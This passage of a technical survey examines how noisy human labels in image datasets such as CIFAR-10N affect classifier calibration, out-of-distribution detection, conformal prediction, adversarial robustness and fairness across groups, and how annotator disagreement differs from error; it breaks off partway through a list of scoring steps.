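Crowd-hpo's favourable averages do not contradict this. Fifteen of its 35 label sets are worst-case sets, so noisy validation evidently works on many sets with a lot of human error. But the summary rankings average over all 35, and Herde and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how the noise level or the number of labels per item affects the result. They also scored every configuration on accuracy alone. Accuracy would not distinguish trace-reg from crowd-ar on dopanim's worst-1 set, where one method's calibration error was nearly twice the other's.

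## Confidence and the detection of unfamiliar inputs after training on noisy labels

On dopanim's worst-1 labels, two methods had the same accuracy but very different calibration errors. Results like this are common because noisy labels affect a classifier's confidence even when they don't change its predictions.

### Why accuracy can survive when calibration does not

Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match how often each label occurs. A network that trains well on noisy labels therefore learns the frequencies of the noisy labels. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, work out what follows when errors fall evenly on all the wrong classes, at a rate ω that may vary between images. If the true probability of a class is g, the probability of seeing it as a noisy label is

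g̃ = (1 − ωK/(K − 1)) g + ω/(K − 1),

where K is the number of classes. As in Zhu and colleagues' result, the best guess stays the same as long as ω is below (K − 1)/K, so accuracy doesn't suffer. But every probability moves towards 1/K. With ten classes and 40% noise, an image that is 95% likely to be a truck gets a probability of 57%, so the classifier is right far more often than its confidence suggests.

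Olmin and Lindsten trained a network on a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in circles. They flipped 20% of the training labels and stopped training early. The network's accuracy on clean test data was 98.4%, against 99.2% without the flips, but its confidence in its predictions was clearly lower.

Early stopping can't fix the wrong probabilities learned with cross-entropy, because it prevents memorization by halting the network near a solution that already has them. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves that a network stopped early stays close to its starting weights and fits the correct labels while essentially ignoring the wrong ones. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* finds that accuracy on a noisy validation set is often enough to pick a nearly optimal epoch. Both results are about which class the network predicts, and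 a network from an epoch chosen for accuracy may still have badly calibrated probabilities.

Symmetric losses such as mean absolute error tend to cause the opposite problem. Suppose 70% of a certain type of image are trucks and 30% are automobiles, and the network gives "truck" a probability of u. Its average penalty is

0.7 × 2(1 − u) + 0.3 × 2u = 1.4 − 0.8u,

which is lowest at u = 1. The network does best by claiming to be certain, though it is right 70% of the time. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no symmetric loss guarantees calibration, even with unlimited clean data.

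The result about cross-entropy assumes evenly spread errors, but human errors are less regular. In the toy problem of sharp and blurred vehicles, worst-of-three selection leaves 91% of sharp trucks with the label "truck" and gives 88% of blurred trucks the label "automobile". A network that learns these frequencies is slightly underconfident on the sharp trucks and confidently wrong on the blurred ones. A single calibration error for all the images would average the two problems.

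### Measuring calibration with noisy labels

Calibration is also hard to check without clean labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that label noise in the evaluation data lowers the network's measured accuracy in each confidence band but does not change the confidence it is compared with.

With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a true accuracy of 90% shows up as 54.4%. A classifier that is 90% confident then looks overconfident by 36 points when it is perfectly calibrated, and anyone who "corrected" it would make it worse. If the noise rate ε is known, the true accuracy A follows from the measured agreement M:

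A = (M − ε/(K − 1)) / (1 − εK/(K − 1)).

Here the correction gives (0.544 − 0.044)/0.556 = 90%. It requires only the average noise rate in each confidence band, which is much easier to estimate than whether each label is wrong.

With human labels, the noise rate probably differs between confidence bands, since annotators and networks both struggle with ambiguous images. Suppose half the predictions are confident and 95% right, with 10% of their labels wrong, and the other half are unsure and 60% right, with 70% of their labels wrong. The overall noise rate is 40%. Using that rate to correct the measured accuracy of both bands gives 146% for the first and 30% for the second. The first figure is clearly impossible, but the second looks plausible even though it is half the true accuracy.

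### The audit of 396 classifiers

Many OOD detectors also rely on the classifier's confidence. The largest test of how label noise affects them is still the 2024 audit by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who trained a convolutional network, an MLP-Mixer and a small transformer on 22 label sets. Four sets were clean, six had real errors and 12 had artificial errors at matching rates. They trained each network on each label set from three random starts and kept an early and a final version, which gave 396 classifiers.

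Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied 20 "post-hoc" detectors to each classifier. These methods compute a score from a finished classifier without retraining it. The unfamiliar images came from seven outside datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, satellite photographs and food, and the researchers took the median AUROC over the seven datasets.

Even training on the aggregate labels of CIFAR-10N, only 9% of which are wrong, lowered the median AUROC over all classifiers and detectors by more than 5%. The table shows results for seven of the detectors on CIFAR-10. The uniform noise has the same 40% rate as the worst-case labels.

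| Detector | What the score uses | Clean labels | Worst-case human labels | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Correlations between features at several depths of the network | 94.45% | 88.60% | 87.98% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class average, in the network's features | 96.07% | 86.74% | 89.20% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the closest training images, in the same features | 93.63% | 86.30% | 84.14% |
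| GradNorm | Size of the gradient | 86.22% | 84.11% | 72.88% |
| Energy | A smoothed maximum of the raw outputs, before they become probabilities | 91.31% | 83.04% | 77.40% |
| Maximum softmax probability | The probability of the predicted class | 91.34% | 82.48% | 80.09% |
| KL matching | Similarity of the probabilities to the average ones for a class | 90.84% | 74.79% | 76.83% |

Each of these figures is the best result from 18 classifiers trained on the same label set, so a single trained network would usually do worse.

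### Splitting the AUROC into correct and incorrect images

Detection gets harder for a simple reason. AUROC compares a random familiar image with a random unfamiliar one, and the classifier either got the familiar image right or got it wrong. For any one outside dataset, therefore,

overall AUROC = accuracy × AUROC(correct against OOD) + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC(incorrect against OOD).

Suppose the first AUROC is 92% and the second is 50%, which is chance. A classifier with 95% accuracy then has an overall AUROC of 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 50 = 89.9%. If label noise lowers its accuracy to 78% and changes nothing else, the overall AUROC falls to 0.78 × 92 + 0.22 × 50 = 82.8%. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell similarly, from 91.34% to 82.48%.

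Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested how well detectors separate misclassified images from unfamiliar ones. Maximum softmax probability had a median AUROC of about 50%, however accurate the classifier was. A network tends to have low confidence in both kinds of image, so low confidence doesn't distinguish them. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 60% or more: GRAM, two versions of the Mahalanobis score, and VIM, which combines the raw outputs with a measure of unusual features. The other medians were all 55% or lower.

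Earlier researchers had noticed that more accurate classifiers make better detectors, and some concluded that improving the classifier was the way to improve detection. But according to the decomposition, higher accuracy helps partly because the classifier makes fewer mistakes that the detector could confuse with unfamiliar inputs. The detector itself may be no better at distinguishing the two.

It is debatable whether this confusion is a fault, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues raise the question. A user who wants a person to check every doubtful image may want the detector to flag the classifier's mistakes too. But the confusion is a fault if the two cases need different treatment, for example if a misread truck should go to an annotator and a picture of food should be thrown away.

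Lower accuracy explains only part of KL matching's decline. If KL matching also had a 50% AUROC on mistakes, the same fall in accuracy would lower its overall AUROC by about 7 points, but it fell by 16. Its scores for correctly classified images must also have become less distinctive, perhaps because label noise blurs the average probabilities that the method compares each image's prediction with.

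### Accurate methods that detect badly

The decomposition suggests that methods like ProMix should largely solve the problem, because they make so few mistakes. At 94% accuracy, the AUROCs above of 92% on correctly classified images and 50% on mistakes would give an overall AUROC of 89.5%. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training classifiers with several methods for noisy labels and using the energy score to detect images from five outside datasets. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10N's worst-case set. The last column uses the decomposition to calculate the AUROC on correctly classified images, assuming 50% on the mistakes.

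| Method | Accuracy | Overall AUROC | Implied AUROC on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 94.2% | 85.9% | 88% |
| UNICON | 93.7% | 93.7% | 97% |
| LongReMix | 92.5% | 73.6% | 76% |
| PSSCL | 91.5% | 84.0% | 87% |
| RRL | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42% |
| L2B | 83.1% | 87.6% | 95% |

UNICON and LongReMix are about equally accurate, but their AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar inputs differ by 20 points. L2B is the least accurate of the six methods but has the second-best AUROC. RRL's detector performs worse than chance.

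Mao and colleagues attribute such failures to "uncertainty collapse", in which misclassified images with low confidence get the same scores as unfamiliar ones. These low-confidence images made up 93% of the mistakes in their pooled data. In their experiments, training DivideMix on noisy labels instead of clean ones lowered the AUROC on its mistakes from about 71% to about 50%, even though it made fewer mistakes. This is evidence that hard images aren't the only cause and that label noise contributes.

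But misclassified images alone can't explain the low AUROCs of LongReMix and RRL in this table. LongReMix got only 7.5% of the images wrong. Even if all of those had looked less familiar than every outside image, the AUROC on its correctly classified images would be at most 73.6/0.925 = 79.6%. For RRL the same limit is 50.1%. Both methods must therefore have given many correctly classified images scores typical of unfamiliar ones. Mao and colleagues' breakdown of CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise supports this, since correctly classified images with low confidence had an AUROC of only about 30%.

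Most of these results come from single runs, and some of the figures look wrong. Five of the six methods have exactly the same AUROC on the aggregate and first random label sets, which would be very unlikely for separately trained networks. ProMix's accuracy is also two points lower than its own paper reports. Differences as large as those between UNICON, LongReMix and RRL probably hold despite these problems, but the exact ranking may not. Across all their settings, Mao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.71 between accuracy and AUROC, so accuracy is still a useful guide to AUROC on average.

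Mao and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by creating artificial points in the network's feature space during training, near the boundaries between classes. They penalized the network unless these points' energy scores differed clearly from those of images with trusted labels. Adding this method to PSSCL raised its AUROC on the worst-case set by 9.7 points and its accuracy by 2.5. They tested it mainly on PSSCL and found that it helps less when the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes.

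### The worst human labels are not the worst case here

In the audit, classifiers trained at the same noise rate had similar accuracies regardless of the type of noise. Wei and colleagues, however, found a 9-point gap for ordinary training. Pooling several kinds of network and several datasets may have hidden a similar gap in the audit.

Most detectors worked better with human errors than with uniform ones. In the full list of best results on CIFAR-10, 16 of the 20 detectors have a higher AUROC with the worst-case human labels than with uniform noise at the same rate. The gap is 11 points for GradNorm and nearly 10 for ASH, which removes most of a network's weaker signals before computing an energy score. The exceptions are KL matching and three of the four detectors that did best on misclassified images (all but GRAM).

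Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain this through the network's confidence. Under uniform noise, the network cannot learn which images have unreliable labels, so it becomes less confident about all of them. At a 40% noise rate, its confidence in even the clearest image of a truck should be about 60%, which leaves little difference between its confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images. When errors are concentrated on certain images, the network can stay confident about the rest.

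Worst-of-three selection may even strengthen this effect. In the toy problem, it makes "truck" the dominant label for sharp trucks and "automobile" the dominant label for blurred ones. A network that learned these labels would be confident about both kinds of truck, so it would misclassify blurred trucks but seldom mistake them for unfamiliar objects. The selection could therefore make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect even though it lowers accuracy.

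Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend testing detectors with uniform noise as a worst case, partly because anyone can generate it. That seems sensible for crowdsourced labels on small images, and on CIFAR-100N 18 of the 20 detectors do worse with uniform noise than with the real labels. It is less clear for other kinds of error. On Clothing1M, whose labels came from the text on shopping sites, 15 of the 20 detectors have a higher best result with uniform noise. Maximum softmax probability, for example, reached 66.0% with the real labels and 73.9% with uniform noise. Since the worst case can differ between datasets, a careful test would use both real and uniform label noise.

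### Early stopping and distance-based detectors

Early stopping improved detection for almost every method in the audit, but among networks stopped early, a given loss of accuracy tended to come with a larger loss of AUROC.

The drawback was greatest for temperature scaling, a common remedy for poor calibration. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and users normally choose the constant that best fits the validation labels. In the audit, detection was worse with the scaled probabilities than with the unscaled ones. Mao and colleagues nevertheless found that settings with a lower calibration error generally had a better AUROC (a correlation of about −0.8). The same damage to the network seems to worsen both calibration and detection, and adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't undo it.

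The detectors that held up best measure distance in the network's feature space and ignore its predicted probabilities. A blurred truck that the network misclassifies as an automobile still looks like many training images, so its features are probably close to theirs. A photograph of a meal may get an equally uncertain prediction but have features far from those of any training image. The Mahalanobis score also doesn't depend on the predicted class, because it uses the distance to the closest class.

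Such detectors also need labels to compute class averages. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared the 50,000 noisy training labels with 1,000 clean ones, and the noisy labels worked better for the Mahalanobis scores, even when over 30% were wrong. An average over thousands of images apparently remains useful despite many wrong labels, while an average over 100 clean images per class depends heavily on which images are chosen. GRAM did slightly better with the clean set.

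Distance-based methods do not guarantee good detection either. GRAM and the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis did well on the convolutional network, but they often scored below 50% on the other two kinds of network. Their place at the top of a table of best results therefore depends on choosing a suitable network.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also ran a harder test. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had to recognize half of the species in a set of bird photographs, or half of the models in a set of aircraft photographs, and flag the others. Despite the pretraining, uniform noise again lowered the AUROC towards 50%, and all 20 detectors were poor at separating the classifier's mistakes from images of unfamiliar classes.

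### NOODLE, a method that trains for both

Most methods for noisy labels correct the network's probabilities, but distance-based detectors use its features. In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) propose NOODLE, a method that works on both the probabilities and the features.

1. For each batch of images, collect the features from the layer before the final one.
2. Find the main directions in which these features vary, as many as there are classes.
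3. Split each image's features into the part that lies along those directions and a remainder.
4. Penalize the remainders, in a way that pushes most of them to zero and lets a few images keep large ones.
5. At the same time, learn a transition matrix for the labels, or use a robust loss.
6. At test time, flag images whose features are far from those of the training images.

Steps 2 to 4 are based on the idea that training on clean labels gives each class its own tight cluster of features, so ten classes need only about ten directions. Label noise spreads the clusters out, and the penalty tightens them again.

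The table gives results on CIFAR-10N's worst-case labels, averaged over six outside datasets. The false alarm column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. Unless stated otherwise, the detector uses nearest-neighbour distance.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
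| Ordinary, maximum softmax probability | 80.79% | 85.49% | 60.15% |
| Ordinary | 80.79% | 92.89% | 32.48% |
| Transition matrix only | 76.26% | 89.66% | 36.28% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 83.49% | 91.50% | 35.75% |
| Co-teaching | 86.34% | 60.68% | 82.14% |
| DivideMix | 80.23% | 91.53% | 39.39% |
| NOODLE | 83.54% | 93.78% | 27.94% |

The first two rows use the same network, and switching the detector from probabilities to distances raises the AUROC by 7.4 points. NOODLE adds another 0.9 points. It has a larger effect on the share of accepted images, at 4.5 points, and improves accuracy by 2.8 points. NOODLE also does better on every measure than the transition matrix alone, which is NOODLE without steps 1 to 4. Co-teaching is the most accurate method in the table but by far the worst at detection.

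Symmetric cross-entropy, a loss that combines cross-entropy with something close to mean absolute error, is missing from the table because Al Azad and Ibrahim report two different results for it. In their main text, a model trained with it accepts 34.53% of unfamiliar images on average, clearly worse than NOODLE, but in their supplement the figure is 25.61%, slightly better than NOODLE. The supplement's figures for two of the outside datasets are almost identical (12.17% and 12.14%, with the same AUROC), and replacing the second with 65.7% would reproduce the main text's average. A copying error in the supplement therefore seems likely, but confirming it would require the original results.

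The baselines are a bigger reason for caution. DivideMix has 80.23% accuracy in Al Azad and Ibrahim's experiments and 92.56% in Wei and colleagues' benchmark. Al Azad and Ibrahim report only 81.22% for it even on clean labels, so their setup must have suited it badly. They also tried several versions of NOODLE and put the best one for each dataset in their main tables. No other group seems to have published a re-test. On the worst-case labels, UNICON had almost the same AUROC in Mao and colleagues' experiments as NOODLE had in Al Azad and Ibrahim's, and its accuracy was ten points higher, though the two studies used different networks and outside datasets.

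### Prediction sets with a promised coverage

Conformal prediction is another way to express uncertainty. The classifier gives a set of classes, such as {truck, automobile}, instead of one, and the method guarantees that the set will contain the right class for, say, 90% of images.

1. Set aside some labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Score each one by how badly its label fits, for example as 1 minus the probability the network gives that label.
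3. Find the threshold that about 90% of these scores fall below.
4. For a new image, include every class whose score is below the threshold.

The guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, because a poor classifier produces larger sets. But it applies only to the kind of label used in step 1. If those labels are noisy, the sets are guaranteed to contain the noisy label 90% of the time.

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that prediction sets calibrated on noisy labels usually still contain the correct class at least as often as promised. They set the threshold with one CIFAR-10H annotator's labels, about 5% of which were wrong, and checked the sets against the majority vote of about 50 annotators. The sets contained the majority's class about 93% of the time, above the promised 90%. Wrong labels usually fit badly and get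 high scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets.

At higher noise rates the sets can become too large to be useful. Suppose a share β of the labels are random draws from all K classes. A set of average size s then contains a noisy label with probability

(1 − β) × coverage of the true class + β × s/K.

With ten classes and β = 20%, the first term is at most 80%, so the sets must average at least five classes to contain 90% of the noisy labels. If 40% of the labels are wrong, as in the worst-case label set, but the errors are spread evenly, the sets must average at least 7.75 classes.

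If β is known, the user can instead solve the equation for the coverage of the true class. A threshold at which the sets average 1.5 classes and contain 75% of the noisy labels has a true coverage of (0.75 − 0.2 × 0.15)/0.8 = 90%, so it already meets the target. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a similar correction for labels with noise added deliberately to protect privacy, where the noise rate is therefore known. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) extends the approach to any known transition matrix. It finds that the safety margins earlier methods add for small samples are far too cautious when there are many classes, and that the corrected sets reached the target coverage even without a margin.

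Coverage can also fall below the promised 90%, as it did when Einbinder and colleagues simulated ten classes with 5% noise and relabelled items of the rarest classes as the most common one. Doctors might make this kind of error if they overlook a rare disease and record "normal". Uniform noise at the same rate instead raised coverage to about 94%. The classifier had been trained on the same kind of noisy labels, so it presumably gave the most common class a high probability for the relabelled items. The wrong labels would then have matched its predictions well and not raised the threshold.

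Systematic annotator errors could have the same effect. Suppose 10% of images are blurred trucks that every annotator labels "automobile", and the network has learned to label them the same way. If the prediction sets for these images contain only "automobile", and the sets for the other images contain the true class 90% of the time, the true coverage is 0.9 × 90% = 81%, and no one could detect the shortfall from the noisy labels.

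Einbinder and colleagues prove that for any nontrivial noise, some way of scoring labels will lower the coverage. A general safeguard is to raise the coverage target by the largest possible distance between the clean and noisy label distributions. (Their formula has the opposite sign, which would make the sets smaller and seems to be a mistake.) With 5% noise on unambiguous images, a user who wants 90% coverage would set the target at 95%. With 40% noise, the target would be 130%, which is impossible, so the safeguard is useless for worst-case labels.

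Later work mostly makes the assumptions explicit. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) derives a "coverage inflation factor" for each class, which determines how far actual coverage departs from the guaranteed level. Narrowing that gap requires a model of the label errors. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) covers data with several annotators per item and can restore the guarantee for the true label only if the noise has a known bound. The 2025 paper on many classes leaves errors that depend on the image to future research. Human label errors mostly do depend on the image, so the evidence behind Einbinder and colleagues' reassuring conclusion comes mainly from mild noise and artificial errors.

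### Small changes that fool the classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Label noise makes such examples easier to find if the network has memorized the wrong labels. A network that fits a truck labelled "automobile" classifies that exact image as an automobile, and usually does the same for a small region around it. With enough training data, many new trucks will be close to such a region, and a small change in the right direction will move them into it.

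*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) showed that any method that fits every noisy label must have many small regions where its predictions are wrong, even if they are nearly optimal elsewhere. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares these regions to raisins in bread. They take up so little space that random changes to an input nearly always miss them, so test accuracy stays high, but a deliberate search finds them easily.

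In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove that if any network fits all the labels in a large enough training set, and some of those labels are randomly wrong, then at least a quarter of inputs are open to attack. The required size depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the space of possible inputs. For MNIST, a rough calculation gives more than 10⁷⁸⁴ images, while real networks become vulnerable with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that the requirement can't be much lower without further assumptions, so the theorem shows how label noise can cause vulnerability but doesn't explain how much of it real networks have. They suspect that the way networks generalize makes the vulnerable regions much larger than they need to be.

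BadLabel showed that the choice of which labels to flip greatly affects accuracy. The choice seems to matter less for vulnerability to altered inputs. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random flips cause at least half as much vulnerability as the most damaging flips, provided there is somewhat more data and the attacker can alter inputs twice as much. Random flips are effective because they spread wrong labels throughout the data, which is also what an attacker would want.

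Human errors are less scattered than uniform noise. Paleka and Sanyal trained 34-layer networks until they fitted every label and then attacked them. With CIFAR-10N's aggregate labels, the network was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, while uniform noise at the same 9% rate made it clearly more vulnerable. Human errors also did less harm than uniform noise on CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to people mislabelling unusual images. They measured how much worse a network does on each image if it hasn't trained on it. The gap was larger for mislabelled images, which suggests that few other images resemble them, so a region of wrong predictions around one would affect few new images.

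Paleka and Sanyal didn't test CIFAR-10N's worst-case set, and the result on the aggregate labels might not hold for it. A majority vote would have corrected most of the worst-case set's wrong labels, so they probably fall on more ordinary images than the aggregate set's wrong labels do.

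## Where annotators' errors fall in practice, and which classes and people bear them

Wei and colleagues collected the errors in CIFAR-10N to study label noise. People who need labels for other purposes run into similar errors, and Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) describe theirs in detail in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*. They want a classifier that uses pictures from 34 public webcams around Mount Fuji to tell travellers how well they can see the mountain.

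Twenty-two people, nearly all of them paid students, sorted the pictures into four classes: perfect, clear, cloudy and obscured. A fifth label marked unusable pictures. One of the researchers had already labelled 2,010 pictures, and the labelling program mixed these into everyone's work as a reference.

Only 49.1% of the votes on these pictures matched the reference exactly, but 95.4% were within one class of it. When "perfect" and "clear" were merged into "good", and "cloudy" and "obscured" into "poor", 90.2% of the votes matched.

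Most of the disagreement was between neighbouring classes. When the reference label was "cloudy", 59% of the votes were "obscured" and only 21% were "cloudy". The written rules define a cloudy picture as one with substantial cloud overlap and an obscured picture as one where the mountain is mostly or completely hidden. People had to judge the boundary between the two, and most placed it differently from the reference. The confusion appeared in every session, and nobody with more than 30 votes on reference pictures chose "cloudy" for more than 41.2% of the cloudy ones. If the reference is right, this is a systematic error, and a majority vote over more people would mostly repeat it.

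Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause. People's answers matched the reference 45–50% of the time in sessions with a leaderboard to motivate them, compared with 51–53% in the two later sessions without one.

The reference labels are themselves inconsistent. Three months after labelling 232 of the pictures, the same researcher labelled them again and changed 54% of the exact labels. That figure probably overstates how much the researcher's judgement of cloud varied. Only 161 of the pictures got one of the four visibility classes both times, so the researcher presumably called the other 71 unusable at least once. If all 71 count as changes, about a third of the remaining 161 also changed. That is still a lot for one person following their own rules, and it makes it hard to say who is wrong about the cloudy pictures. Bible and colleagues conclude that the exact class is not a clean target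 and recommend reporting the coarser measures beside it.

### Labelling as measurement

A label can differ from the reference because the picture is hard, because the annotator has a habit, or because the annotator slipped that day. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these causes with a model borrowed from psychology and survey research, where people have long studied errors in test scores and questionnaire answers. The chance that annotator i labels item j correctly on occasion t is

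P(correct) = Φ(μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt).

Here μ_j stands for item j's true value, β_j for its difficulty, ρ_i for annotator i's lasting tendencies, and σ_ijt for passing influences such as tiredness. Φ turns the sum into a probability. For tasks where people can reasonably read the same item differently, Chew and colleagues add a term δ_ij, which shifts the true value to annotator i's own interpretation.

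The model was tested on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later, the same four people judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. These judgments give two ways to define an error. The table shows how much the tendency to err varied between items and between annotators, as standard deviations in log-odds.

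| What counts as an error | Between items | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| The annotator later rejects their own answer | 0.05 | 1.19 |

When an error means disagreeing with the consensus, an item one standard deviation harder than average doubles the odds of an error, while an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average raises them by about a third. The item hardly affects the odds if an error instead means changing one's own answer two months later. People often disagreed with the consensus on an item and still stood by their answer after those two months.

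Ambiguity had the largest effect on disagreement with the consensus. Under the fitted model, a typical annotator disagrees with the consensus on about 6% of clear items and 35% of ambiguous ones. The comparison is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous.

They conclude that individual interpretations describe this task better than a single truth does, but their results look more like a mixture of hard items and personal standards, which Chew and colleagues expect for most tasks. Their test compares how much an answer's acceptance depends on the item, on who wrote the answer, on who judged it, and on the particular pair of people. If individual interpretations dominate, they expect writers and pairs to differ much more than items do. The variance was 0.94 for items, but only 0.02 for writers and 0.23 for pairs. The variance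 between judges was larger, at 1.16, but that may just mean that some people are stricter. With four annotators, all of these estimates except the one for items are rough.

### How an average hides a concentrated loss

Errors that cluster on a few classes can greatly reduce accuracy on those classes with little effect on overall accuracy. Bible and colleagues trained the same network on three sets of labels and tested it on 3,720 other pictures. Each single-class column gives the share of that class's pictures that the network got right.

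| Training labels | Overall | Perfect | Clear | Cloudy | Obscured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,147 older labels | 62.7% | 76.5% | 36.1% | 26.2% | 93.9% |
| 6,147 from the new annotators | 66.2% | 75.5% | 44.6% | 32.2% | 95.0% |
| 14,049 from the new annotators | 70.2% | 75.0% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 84.0% |

With the older labels, the network recognized only about a quarter of the cloudy pictures. Overall accuracy was still 62.7%, partly because 41% of the test pictures were obscured and the network was very good at those. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that common classes can dominate such averages and hide weak results on rarer ones.

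Large changes in individual classes can also be missed in the average. Overall accuracy rose by about 4 points when the number of new labels increased from 6,147 to 14,049, but accuracy on cloudy pictures rose by 27 points and accuracy on obscured ones fell by 11. The extra labels may not be the only reason, because Bible and colleagues matched the smaller set, but not the larger one, to the older labels' mix of classes. The test labels are also single votes from the new annotators, so these figures measure agreement with the annotators' idea of "cloudy".

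An overall accuracy of 95% can hide an even worse failure. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 40 of which are blurred trucks.

| Images | Number | Classifier A gets right | Classifier B gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred trucks | 40 | 8 | 38 |
| All others | 960 | 942 | 912 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

Classifiers A and B are both 95% accurate overall, but on blurred trucks B is right 95% of the time and A only 20%. If A controlled a toll gate, drivers whose trucks looked blurred in the images would pay the wrong charge four times out of five. Nobody would learn this from A's overall accuracy, because a group that makes up 4% of the images can lower it by at most 4 points, even if the classifier gets all of them wrong.

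Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem, but only if someone had marked which trucks are blurred. It is also less precise, since a measured accuracy of 20% on 40 images has a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with 1.4 points for overall accuracy.

The main results that Wei and colleagues published for CIFAR-10N are overall accuracies, which can be high even if there are large differences between classes. ProMix misclassified 366 of the 10,000 test images. If those mistakes were spread evenly, accuracy would be about 96% in every class, but if they were all on trucks, accuracy on trucks would be 63%. The real distribution is probably much closer to even, but we would check trucks and automobiles first, since the workers confused them far more than any other pair.

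### Rare items, and groups with noisier labels

Even random errors harm some items more than others. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that memorizing wrong labels affects rare and common items differently, and that existing methods for handling label noise are more likely to fail on the rare ones.

Suppose there are two classes, 30% of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong, and the network in effect takes a majority vote over the labels of similar images.

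| Similar images in the training set | Chance that most of their labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% |
| 11 | 7.8% |
| 101 | Less than 0.01% |

Although the annotators here are equally careful with every image, a network would often learn the wrong class for a rare kind of image and almost never for a common one. Errors on rare items also lower average accuracy only slightly, so someone who tunes a method for accuracy has little reason to notice them. The 2021 paper raises particular concern about cases in which the rare items come from a historically disadvantaged population that is scarce in the data.

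More data of the same kind would solve this problem, because the errors here are random and not systematic.

Noise rates can also differ between groups, and a method that assumes one rate for everybody will then treat them unequally. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong for a large group and 40% for a small one that makes up a tenth of the data. The overall noise rate is 13%. For an item that certainly belongs to one of two classes, the correct label then appears 90% of the time in the large group and 60% of the time in the small one. Correcting both for a noise rate of 13% gives

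- large group: (0.90 − 0.13)/0.74 = 104%
- small group: (0.60 − 0.13)/0.74 = 64%

The first figure would become 100% in practice. The predicted class is right for both groups, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but the classifier's confidence is much too low for the small group. If a company automatically accepts only predictions above 80% confidence, every such case from the small group has to wait for human review, while none from the large group does.

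Methods that select labels by their loss could widen the gap. A network takes longer to fit images that resemble few others, so these methods are more likely to discard those images' labels even when they are correct. Some methods, such as DivideMix, then replace the discarded labels with the network's own predictions, which are probably worst for the groups it has learned least about. We should therefore expect loss-based selection to help most where the network already does well. Overall accuracy does not show the size of this effect, which depends on the data.

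### When disagreement is not an error

An annotator's label and the reference can differ and both be right when an image fits more than one class, as with the CIFAR-100 pictures of a man holding a flatfish, though the discussion above counts every such difference as a mistake. Asking annotators to mark everything they see would probably remove these disagreements, but it would not help with the roughly 20% of snakes and worms that workers mistook for each other.

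In other tasks, people disagree because they hold different views. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) collects several examples. In a set of about 24,000 tweets, a majority of annotators called 5% hate speech, but they were unanimous about only 1.3%, so roughly three-quarters of the tweets labelled as hate speech had at least one dissenter. Feminist and anti-racist activists label hate speech differently from each other and from amateurs. In another study, giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to make them agree.

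Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors, such as misread instructions and careless clicks, from "human label variation", which comes from real ambiguity or differing values. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce the errors, but they argue against trying to eliminate the variation. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of two language model answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

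Majority voting removes both kinds of disagreement, and the views it removes are mostly those of small groups. Suppose a fifth of the annotators belong to a group that finds certain comments offensive, and the other annotators don't find them offensive. If five randomly chosen annotators label each comment and none makes a mistake, the group's members are the majority for only 6% of these comments. The other 94% are labeled "not offensive", even if they are about that group. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes work in which keeping the disagreement revealed such minority views and improved accuracy and calibration.

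### Scoring against individual people

If people disagree about the right answer, a classifier that matches the majority perfectly will still seem wrong to many of them. Gordon and colleagues measure how many, after accounting for disagreement caused by carelessness.

1. Estimate how often people contradict themselves when they get the same question again. Many crowdsourced datasets contain repeated questions as attention checks.
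2. Use this rate to estimate each person's "primary label", the answer they would give most often if they labelled the item many times.
3. Compare the classifier's prediction with everyone's primary labels instead of with one label per item.

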